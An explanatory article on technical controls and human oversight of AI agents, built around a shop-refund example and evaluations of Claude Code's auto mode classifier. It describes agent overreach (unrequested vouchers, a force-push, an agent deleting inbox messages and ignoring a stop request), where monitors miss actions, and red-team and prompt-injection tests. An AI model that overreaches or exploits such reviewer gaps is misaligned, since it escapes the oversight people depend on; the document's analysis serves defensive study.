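# Pairing technical controls with human oversight in AI systems, and checking that intended actions occur

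## What are technical controls, human controls and intended actions?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through software tools, as well as producing text. For example, an agent with access to a shop's payment system can send a refund as well as explain the refund policy. Because agents change files, accounts and machines, the organisations that run them need technical and human controls to keep those changes within bounds. Technical controls are limits or checks that software enforces without a person deciding the case, such as a spending cap. Human controls are a person's powers to approve, refuse, change, stop or reverse what the system does. Both exist so that the system takes the actions people intended, though "intended" needs a more careful definition than the other two terms.

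### What happens when an agent calls a tool

Most agents that businesses now adopt are built around a language model. The model takes in text and produces text, and ordinary software around it carries out actions such as moving money or sending an email. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research on agents, calls this software the harness and treats an agent as a configuration of four parts: the model, the harness, the environment in which actions take effect, and the person or institution that delegates the task.

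In a tool call, the harness first gives the model the task and a list of available tools, with the inputs each one requires. The model produces a short structured request that names an operation and fills in the inputs. The harness passes this request to the relevant service, which can check who is calling and whether the inputs have the right format. The service then carries out the operation, records it and returns a result. The result goes back to the model as text, and the model produces either another request or a final message.

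In an invented case, a customer of an online shop reports that a kettle arrived broken, and a clerk instructs the agent to refund that one order to the original card and email the customer. The agent needs three calls: to look up the order, issue the 60-dollar refund and send the email. Most of the controls belong on the refund and the email because they change something in the world, while the lookup only reads data.

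Some errors arise in the tool call itself. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists calls to tools that do not exist, calls to the wrong tool, and calls to the right tool with the wrong input. A call to a nonexistent tool normally just produces an error. A refund call with another order's number is worse, because it can pass every format check and the refund is then paid for the wrong order.

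IMDA also separates an agent's action-space (the range of things it can do) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps). Tools and permissions determine the action-space, while instructions and the degree of human involvement determine the autonomy. The two can vary independently. The refund agent might have access to every account in the shop but need a clerk's approval at each step, or it might run unattended but be able to refund only kettles.

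### Before, during and after an action

Controls differ in when they act and in who settles the case. For the refund agent, one example of each combination would be:

| | Software settles the case | A person settles the case |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | The payment service rejects any refund larger than the order's total | A supervisor approves each refund above 500 dollars before the service sends it |
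| During a run of actions | A counter cuts off the agent's access after ten refunds in one minute | A team leader watching the live log sees refunds pile up on one card and presses stop |
| After the action | A nightly program compares the ledger with the refund requests and reverses duplicates | A bookkeeper reads a sample of refunds each week and recovers wrong payments |

The middle row refers to a run of actions because a single refund call finishes too quickly for anyone to interrupt. In the top row, software and people often share a permission gate, which is the point where a proposed action goes ahead, stops, or goes to a person before it runs. Passing the action to a person is called escalation.

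Controls that act before an action can prevent harm, but those that act afterwards can only repair it, and how well they do so depends on whether the action can be undone. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, where a mistake can be fixed by rescheduling, with one that sends email to outside parties. The refund task includes both kinds of action. A weekly review may recover 60 dollars sent to the wrong card, but it can't retrieve an email sent to a stranger.

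### In, on and over the loop

Much writing on human control describes the person's position relative to a "loop" of machine decisions. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, issued by Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) in 2020, gives the usual three labels. With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and nothing happens unless the person acts, as when a doctor uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and then makes the final one. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it, as when a website suggests products. With a human over the loop, the person monitors the system and can take over, as when a driver changes a navigation system's settings during a trip. PDPC treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as the same thing. Other writers use further variants, so readers can learn little about the person's role from the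 label alone.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a person in the loop from a person on the loop by cause and effect rather than position. When a person is in the loop, the process cannot produce its output without that person's contribution. When a person is on the loop, the process runs by default, but the person can prevent, change or override the result. The roles can be told apart by what happens if the person does nothing. If the refund waits, the person is in the loop. If it goes ahead, the person is on the loop, or out of it if no intervention was possible.

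The test separates two arrangements that look nearly identical on a screen. In one, the supervisor sees a request to approve a refund, and in the other, a notice that the refund will go out in sixty seconds unless the supervisor cancels it. If the supervisor is at lunch, the first design delays the refund, while the second sends it without review. Baum and Laux point out that a well-known scale of automation levels puts approval and a time-limited veto on neighbouring steps, as if they differed only in degree.

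A person on the loop may monitor the system live, which is the familiar form, or review its work periodically. In the setting of *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), for example, tutors read records of conversations between students and an AI system and give feedback on its answers. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory form, in which someone sets the boundaries in advance and revises them based on what happens. By that account, the manager who sets and adjusts the shop's refund cap is also on the loop, even though software applies the cap to each case.

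One person can hold several of these positions at once. In Baum and Laux's example of an autonomous car, the driver must confirm each lane change (in the loop) and may override the choice of route (on the loop). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, but the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

A supervisor who must click "approve" on every refund, and does so without looking, is in the loop in the causal sense. Baum and Laux deny that this makes her an overseer, because they require an overseer to be prepared, monitor consciously and have a real ability to intervene. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, is one reason a supervisor might approve without looking.

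*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that agents ask their own users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. For example, a clerk who orders a refund also checks it, and is badly placed to notice that ordering it was a mistake. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes no one else is available to check, and suggest that a structurally independent reviewer at a higher level look at patterns across many decisions.

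### Control and oversight

Laws and company policies often use "control" and "oversight" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes them and calls both "supervision". It defines control as operational activity before or during a system's use that aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and it detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. By these definitions, the supervisor's approval of a large refund is control, and the bookkeeper's weekly sample is oversight.

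The distinction between oversight and control matters because oversight prevents a failure only when it leads to some control. For example, an alarm about odd refunds doesn't stop them unless a person or program can block them. When a company is asked about control, describing its audit committee doesn't answer the question.

The border between control and oversight is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood describe "active oversight", in which a person watches a running system and intervenes, as a way of triggering control. They also say that a quality inspector at the end of a factory line can be described as oversight of the line, or as a control inside a larger system that includes the inspector. They leave the choice to management, provided that the documentation states it. For the refund agent, the better guide is when the effect occurs. The nightly comparison program can stop a wrong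 payment if the shop holds refunds until the comparison is done, but it can only find the error if the money has already gone. Baum and Laux use the same criterion when they class a batch review before release with live monitoring, however many hours the review takes.

### The chain behind an intended action

An intended action is one that the responsible person authorised, that had the effect they meant, and that had no material side effects they did not ask for. "Material" can reasonably be read as covering any side effect the responsible person would have wanted to hear about first, which excludes trivia such as a new line in a log file. It helps to consider the three conditions separately, because any one can fail while the others hold.

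1. The agent's reading of the request matches what the requester meant. If the customer has two recent orders and the agent picks the other one, it can execute the refund flawlessly and still refund the wrong thing.
2. The requester had the authority to ask. A clerk with a limit of 50 dollars cannot authorise a refund of 60, however clear the instruction.
3. The rules permit the action. The shop may allow refunds only within 30 days of purchase, while the agent's login works just as well on day 45.
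4. The tools do what the plan assumed. Some email tools save a draft and wait for someone to release it, in which case the customer hears nothing.
5. Someone, or some independent record, observes the effect. Suppose the payment service is slow to answer and the agent sends the refund request again. Until somebody looks at the ledger, nobody knows whether the customer received 60 dollars or 120.
6. Nothing material came on top. An agent that adds a 10-dollar voucher by way of apology has committed overreach, an action beyond what the task authorised, even if the customer is delighted.

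The observation link differs slightly from the others because a refund that nobody checks may still be correct. But every later step then relies on a guess about the refund, and the double payment shows that this guess can itself cause harm.

IMDA distinguishes erroneous actions, such as making an appointment on the wrong date, from unauthorised ones, which fall outside the agent's permitted scope. An organisation has to look for both, because an agent may refund the wrong order while staying within its permissions, or exceed them by making a refund on day 45 that the clerk wanted. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly distinguish the model's output, the agent's decision and the agent's action. Zhu and Cai note that when an agent's tool call matches a test's reference answer, the match does not establish that the action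 was authorised or that the desired final state came about.

When the refund task ends, the agent reports in a closing message that it has refunded the order to the original card and emailed the customer. At least three failures could have occurred without appearing in that message.

- The 60 dollars became store credit, because the refund tool falls back on credit when a field is empty. The tool returned "success", and the message repeats the wording of the clerk's request.
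- The payment service accepted the refund, but the card had expired and the bank rejected the payment a day later. The agent's task was over by then.
- The agent also cancelled the customer's other open order. Both statements in the message are true, and the cancellation is simply absent.

In the first two cases the message is a false success, a claim of completion that the state contradicts. In the third, every statement in the message is true, so a line-by-line check would find no error. Zhu and Cai therefore want verification to compare the observed state with the delegated objective and its constraints, instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. For the shop, this end-state check means reading the payment ledger, the sent mail and the customer's other orders.

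### Miss rate and false alarm rate

Controls are imperfect and can make two kinds of error. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of wrong or dangerous actions that a control lets through. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 proposed refunds reach a control and 50 of them are wrong.

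| | Control stops it | Control lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Acceptable refund | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The miss rate is 10 out of 50 wrong refunds, or 20 per cent. The false alarm rate is 95 out of 950 correct refunds, or 10 per cent. Because correct refunds far outnumber wrong ones, about seven in ten of the 135 stopped refunds are false alarms, and only 40 are wrong. The same arithmetic applies when the control is a person who approves or refuses.

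A single accuracy figure does not show any of this. The control in the table handles 895 of the 1,000 refunds correctly, an accuracy of 89.5 per cent. A control that never stopped a refund would catch no errors, yet its accuracy would be 95 per cent.

Making a control stricter usually lowers the miss rate and raises the false alarm rate, and the right balance depends on how harmful each kind of error is. PDPC describes Suade Labs, whose software helps financial institutions with regulatory reporting. The firm generally tuned its model to favour false positives, then learned from user research that some customers preferred the opposite, so it kept a person over the loop to adjust the setting.

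A low miss rate also doesn't measure how many actions never reach the control, or what happens after it detects one. Where no better measure is available, Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If the nightly program checks 90 per cent of wrong refunds and detects 80 per cent of those, and the shop recovers the money in half of the detected cases, the shop corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36 per cent, of the wrong refunds.

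Every figure here depends on knowing that 50 refunds were wrong, which a real shop does not know. Nothing distinguishes the ten misses from the 855 good refunds that also went through, so to estimate a miss rate, someone has to separately check the refunds the control let through, or plant known errors and count how many it stops.

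## What do technical controls stop, and what do they miss?

Technical controls are either fixed limits or automatic reviewers. A fixed limit, such as a refund cap, is a rule that software applies the same way every time, but it covers only the situations its writers anticipated. An automatic reviewer, usually a language model, judges each proposed action in context. It can handle situations that no rule mentions, but it makes mistakes, so its value depends on how often it makes them.

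### Fixed limits

Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency*, a short catalogue of controls for AI agents, lists sandboxing, tool allowlists, limits on rate and scope, and kill switches. For the shop's refund agent, the common fixed limits would work like this:

| Fixed limit | What it guarantees | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions attached to the agent's login | The agent can't open the payroll system | A refund on the wrong order, if the login covers all orders |
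| An allowlist of the only tools the agent may call | The agent can't call any other tool | An email to the wrong customer, sent with a listed tool |
| Isolation in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks | A mistake inside the sandbox damages nothing outside it | Anything that passes through a connection the task needs, such as the payment service |
| Caps on amounts and rates | No refund exceeds the order's total, and access ends after ten refunds in a minute | Ten wrong refunds, each within its order's total |
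| Undo, through backups or reversible payments | The shop can restore a deleted record | An email that has already gone out, or a deletion that nobody notices until the backup has expired |

The guarantees hold only if software outside the model enforces the limit on every path to the action. An instruction in the prompt doesn't enforce it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to.

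A well-enforced limit still checks only the properties its author chose, and those don't include which order the clerk meant. Permission can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund that is legitimate while a delegation is active and forbidden after it is revoked. The software accepts both refunds if nobody updates the login.

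Technical controls can work exactly as configured and still stop little, because people often set limits more loosely than the work requires. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, but users could write rules that let chosen commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, 5 per cent of active command-line users had rules allowing every shell command, and another 43 per cent had rules that Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

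Tight limits also have drawbacks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. One alternative is to let a model choose new permissions for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared two models for this. RoBERTa-large, a text classifier trained for the purpose, removed at least one permission the task needed in 21 per cent of tasks. Claude Haiku, a general language model given a few examples, did so in 11 per cent, but it left more risk from unnecessary permissions.

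### Rules about consequences

Most fixed limits refer to tools, file paths or amounts. People without a technical background are more likely to think about consequences, such as spending money or deleting something. Yan built a program that lets the user set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels the tool with the consequences it can have. When the agent calls a tool, ordinary software looks up the labels and applies the strictest matching rule.

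The rule is fixed, but the labels can be wrong. Yan compared them with the judgements of three human annotators on 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. On the 100 tools not used to refine the model's instructions, the model agreed with the annotators on the main kind of action for 90 per cent and on the complete set of action labels for 69 per cent. Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules let through 14 per cent of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4 per cent of the tools they should have left alone.

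The program can ask the user when the model reports low confidence in a label. This reduced misses from 14 to 11 per cent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. Asking did not help more because the model made most of its mistakes with high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold. Labels could also change between runs. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels, while ten clear tools kept the same labels every time.

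Even with better labels, a further problem would remain, because the model labels what a tool can do in general, not what an individual call does. If one payment tool both refunds customers and charges them, a rule that blocks charges also blocks refunds. Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own, and did not test tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. The labelling errors did not affect Yan's separate user study, which used labels a researcher had checked.

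### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, a permission setting in Claude Code, checks individual calls. It matters partly because many people now use it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the default mode for terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic designed it mainly for two kinds of failure. One is overreach by an agent that is trying to help, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The other is an honest mistake about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as the agent's own.

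In the March 2026 design, each tool call falls into one of three tiers.

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and text search, run without review. So do actions that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules that it recognises as broad enough to permit arbitrary code, though Anthropic acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run without review. They are frequent, and developers can inspect them afterwards through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file.
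3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March) that decides whether to allow or block the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier works in two stages. First, a fast filter instructed to err on the side of blocking gives a one-word answer without written reasoning. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the same model reviews the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second answer is final. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower, more expensive second stage runs on only a few.

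The slower stage re-examines only the actions that the fast filter blocked, so it can reduce false alarms but never add to them. It cannot reduce misses, because it doesn't review the actions that the filter allowed, and it may add misses by releasing dangerous actions that the filter had stopped.

The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty blocking rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, and skipping review or affecting other people's work. The classifier checks the action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, then against what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation,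 because the job may belong to someone else.

To make these decisions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's prose and the tool results. Anthropic removes the prose because the agent could sway the classifier with persuasive justifications, such as a claim that the user implicitly approved the action earlier. It removes the tool results because web pages and files may contain hostile instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A separate program scans tool results for such instructions and adds a warning for the agent.

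Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The classifier performed worse on overeager actions when it saw the agent's prose and the tool results. When it saw only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search result or made it up.

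### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its own employees, on real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on synthetic attempts to send data where it shouldn't go.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real tool calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
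| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

At these rates, the fast filter alone would needlessly block about 850 of 10,000 harmless calls, while the two stages together would block about 40. But with both stages, roughly nine of the 52 overeager actions get through, compared with three or four with the filter alone. Using both may make sense for a programmer whose agent makes hundreds of calls in a session. A business whose agent sends money might prefer the fast filter alone and tolerate the interruptions.

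Fifty-two cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. Nine were missed, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 9 to 30 per cent for the rate on actions of this kind.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for how the cases were collected or used. The collection contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, and those that escape notice may also be harder for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the 6.6 per cent probably makes the filter look somewhat better than it is.

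Whether 17 per cent is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic considers it a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action.

### Related consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger, for instance that a command would delete something, but it accepted something in the conversation that resembled approval without establishing whether it covered that particular action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes). The classifier accepted this as approval for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, although the request didn't mention one. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as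 covering later actions too.

The same thing could easily happen in the shop if a clerk writes "please sort out this customer's complaint" and the agent adds an apology voucher to the refund. The voucher is related to the request, but the clerk did not authorise it. A reviewer has to check what the request permits, and how much, as well as whether the action serves its goal.

Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The difficulty extends beyond Anthropic's product. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists four design problems for such reviewers: what user authorisation means, when to step in, where information may safely go, and how much the reviewer should be shown. On authorisation, it notes that a reviewer has to obtain informed consent without disrupting tasks that may run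 for days.

### A test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on cases where consent is hard to judge. Its AmPermBench benchmark contains 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. The requests vary in how explicit they are, how many items they could cover and how much is at stake. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the agent could change and which it had to leave alone. Items in the two groups often had similar names.

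An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the requests in a simulated environment and attempted 253 changes. Claude Opus compared each change with the fixed lists, and a human annotator agreed with its results on 44 of 50 sampled changes.

| | Unsafe changes | Missed | Safe changes | Wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |
| Changes the classifier reviewed | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
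| File edits exempt from review | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |

In 64 of the 115 misses in the table, the classifier reviewed the action and allowed it. In the other 51, it never received the action because auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder, so a better classifier would not have caught them. Ji and colleagues argue that version control is a weaker safeguard when the project folder holds live operational records and not just source code. *Shall We Approve?* (October 2026) reports that the exemption was still in place in version 2.1.288.

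The classifier became stricter when more was at stake, but it was not much better at telling good actions from bad ones. Between low-impact and high-impact settings, its miss rate fell from 88.1 to 74.7 per cent, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2 to 34.8 per cent. Auto mode only slightly increased the share of tasks the same agent completed safely, from 29.7 per cent without any permission checks to 32.8 per cent. All of the gain came from service restarts. Results for branches and computing jobs did not change, and those for deleting stored files got slightly worse.

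The 81 per cent figure may not reflect auto mode's miss rate in ordinary work, because the test used one agent model, ran each request once, and simulated the tools. One kind of task, deleting stored files, also accounts for 84 of the 142 unsafe changes and 78 of the 115 misses. Excluding those deletions, auto mode missed 37 of 58 unsafe changes, or 64 per cent, which is still far above Anthropic's figure.

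### The retest with Apollo Research

Anthropic later changed the classifier after a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems and also sells a monitoring product. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks, including attempts to leak data, into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. In response, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public or private and whether it contains work that a command would discard. This information replaces some of what was lost by removing tool results, without giving the classifier the agent's arguments.

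Apollo then ran a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the earlier version had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic studied while making its changes, so the held-out set is better evidence of a general improvement. If the miss rate on that set also started at 12 per cent, it would have fallen to just under 8 per cent. Anthropic did not publish the number of attacks or a new false alarm rate, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval or tell whether the classifier now blocks more harmless actions.

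Anthropic has also added "hard denies", which are categories of action that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks for them. One example is sending secrets outside the organisation. The classifier doesn't have to judge whether the user consented to these actions, but it still has to recognise that an action belongs to a category. A hard deny can therefore fail if the classifier misjudges the action, whereas a blocked network connection doesn't depend on that judgement.

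The results of a separate prompt injection test are harder to credit to auto mode. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against each of three recent Claude models running in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the same generation of models with permission checks turned off, so auto mode had very little left to stop.

### Why the miss rates differ

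The figures of 7, 17 and 81 per cent differ mainly because the tests contain different actions. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work in which the agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and they warn against comparing their result directly with Anthropic's. Apollo's attacks were more malicious than anything Anthropic expects from Claude unprompted. An attempt to send secrets to a stranger breaks a rule no matter who asked for it, but whether cancelling a job is harmful depends on whose job it is.

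The counting also differs, because the 81 per cent includes file edits that no reviewer examined. The 70.3 per cent figure is a fairer measure of the classifier's judgement. The software had also changed by the time of the retest. Ji and colleagues tested the April version of auto mode, before Anthropic announced the changes that followed Apollo's attacks, so their result may not hold for later versions.

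Ambiguity probably explains much of the rest. Jing and colleagues tested reviewers on requests where the evidence of permission was written out in full. They kept the action the same and changed only the evidence, for example by making a permission active in one version and withdrawn in another, so a reviewer that always allowed or always blocked would be wrong half the time. Two of the eight reviewers, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS Safeguard, judged all 160 test cases correctly. These were different models on a different task, so the comparison with auto mode is loose, but the result suggests that a capable reviewer can apply stated permissions and that inferring unstated ones is harder.

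The other six reviewers did worse, even though they had the evidence. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A refund or a file transfer contains nothing offensive, so a content filter is unlikely to stop it.

### When a block is not a decision

Jing and colleagues also found that a reviewer can look effective because its answers are unusable. In one set-up, they asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a structured answer with findings and supporting evidence. None of the 80 forbidden actions got through, but the model correctly refused only 22 of them. In the other 58 cases, its answer was in an unusable format and the software blocked the action by default. The same fault blocked legitimate work, and only 10 of 80 permitted actions went ahead. When the researchers forced the output into a valid format, 71 of the permitted actions went ahead,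 and the forbidden ones were all still blocked.

Blocking by default is a reasonable choice when a reviewer fails. But the organisation may count these failures as successful detections and learn how the model actually decides only after repairing the format. In repeated runs with the repaired format, Qwen3.5-9B allowed up to six forbidden actions. Recording the reason for each block lets an organisation distinguish reviewer failures from successful detections.

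Adding a second automatic reviewer doesn't necessarily help. Jing and colleagues tested models on 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, ordinary software that decides who may do what. Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly refused ten. When GPT-OSS Safeguard also had to agree, the wrong approval disappeared, but Safeguard rejected 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had allowed. Jing and colleagues warn that after repeated false refusals, users may switch off the reviewer or grant broader permissions.

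These requests didn't need a language model, because the access-control software already computes the correct answer from the written policy. Likewise, the payment service can check the shop's 30-day refund limit against the purchase date. A reviewer is more useful for questions the shop can't reduce to a rule, such as whether "sort out this complaint" includes a voucher, but reviewers also make most of their mistakes on those questions.

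## How well do people notice a wrong action?

A shop supervisor can ask the clerk who wrote "please sort out this customer's complaint" whether that includes giving a voucher. She may also know that the same customer reported a broken kettle last month, or that the shop stopped giving vouchers in the spring. An automatic reviewer has this information only if it appears in the records it receives. A person can also reverse a decision and be held accountable for it. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, cites work by Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) that identifies eight roles for a person in the loop, including correcting errors and limiting the harm from bad outcomes.

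A supervisor who is accountable for a refund can correct it only if she notices that it is wrong. Knowing the context seems to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) varied the information that professional radiologists received. Contextual information, which the AI did not have, improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The radiologists gave those predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan and then learns that the AI flagged the scan may count the same shadow as two pieces of evidence.

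### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer may approve wrong refunds because she can't tell them from correct ones, or because she can tell but is reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

The theory assumes that each case leaves the reviewer with an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong refunds look worse on average, but the two groups overlap. A correct refund for an odd amount can seem suspicious, and a refund on the wrong order can seem routine. The reviewer objects when the impression passes her threshold. Her sensitivity depends on how far apart the two groups are. In the simplest version, both follow bell-shaped normal curves of equal width, and *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility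 in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between their means in standard deviations. The two error rates are enough to calculate it:

d′ = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. Someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

Suppose a supervisor reviews the 1,000 refunds from the earlier example and has the same error rates as the control, 20 per cent misses and 10 per cent false alarms. Her d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.1), or 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. After an expensive mistake, her manager tells her to be more careful. She starts objecting on weaker suspicion and now misses only 10 per cent. But she has no new information, so her d′ is still 2.12, which means her false alarm rate rises to 20 per cent.

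| | d′ | Wrong refunds caught, of 50 | Good refunds stopped, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 2.12 | 40 | 95 |
| After the warning | 2.12 | 45 | 190 |
| With better information instead | 2.56 | 45 | 95 |

With the warning, the supervisor catches five more wrong refunds but also stops 95 more good ones. A manager who counts only the wrong refunds caught would conclude that she had become better at spotting them, when she had only become quicker to object. To catch the same 45 wrong refunds without the extra stops, she needs information that helps her tell them from good ones more clearly, such as the customer's original message beside the order.

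### Why rare errors get through

The best threshold depends on how common errors are. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates it from the frequency of the thing to be detected and the costs and benefits of each outcome. In its usual form, the formula is:

β* = ((1 − P) / P) × V

P is the share of refunds that are wrong, and V is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The result, β*, is the supervisor's threshold for objecting. She should object only if her impression is at least β* times as likely to come from a wrong refund as from a correct one.

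If missing a wrong refund is as bad as objecting to a correct one, and half of all refunds are wrong, β* is 1 and a supervisor with a d′ of 2.12 misses 14 per cent of the wrong ones. If one refund in 20 is wrong, β* rises to 19 and she misses 63 per cent. At one in 200, she misses 92 per cent. Her ability is the same in all three cases, but when wrong refunds are rare, most suspicious refunds are fine, so objecting is seldom worthwhile.

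For many tasks, it is unrealistic to treat a miss and a false alarm as equally harmful. If a miss is 19 times as harmful, the best threshold gives a miss rate of 14 per cent when one action in 20 is wrong, and 52 per cent when one in 200 is. These figures assume an ideal reviewer who minimises total harm, and a real one may do worse, especially late in a long session. An organisation that replaces its agent with a more accurate one should therefore expect fewer errors, but should also expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of them.

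A machine's output changes the best threshold in the same way. Suppose the automatic control in the earlier refund example screens the refunds before the supervisor sees them. Of the 135 it flags, 40 are wrong, but of the 865 it passes, only 10 are. She has good reason to object readily to flagged refunds and rarely to the others. Some deference to a machine is therefore sensible, but it becomes automation bias when people defer more than the machine's accuracy justifies. Researchers plant errors to distinguish sensible deference from automation bias.

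### Teachers and a wrong grade

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers one student exercise each, with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a list marking each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. The proposed grade was either too harsh (four answers were correct, so the work deserved 8) or too lenient (one was correct, so it deserved 2). The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, then asked them to grade the work themselves.

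The proposed grade was always three points off. In the harsh version, the teachers' grades were still off by an average of 1.38 points when the proposal came from a colleague and 1.58 when it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location, the researchers estimated a difference of 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they report as a 22 per cent larger error. The unadjusted difference is 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

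Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one researcher's university, reports that teachers were less likely to correct the AI's harsh grade. The paper uses similar wording, but its main measure is the average size of the remaining error. That average could be the same whether a few more teachers left the 5 unchanged or many teachers corrected it slightly less.

In the lenient version, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's, not a statistically significant difference. A combined analysis supports the claim that the label mattered more when the grade was too harsh. But the confidence interval for this difference in the lenient version runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the label's effect there could still be as large as in the harsh version.

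The AI label also explains only a small part of the error. Even when teachers believed that a colleague had proposed the grade, they left roughly half of a three-point error in place, although the answers in front of them were already marked. Many probably anchored on the 5, staying close to the first number they saw. Some may have had other reasons to depart from the list, since several said they take illness or learning difficulties into account when grading.

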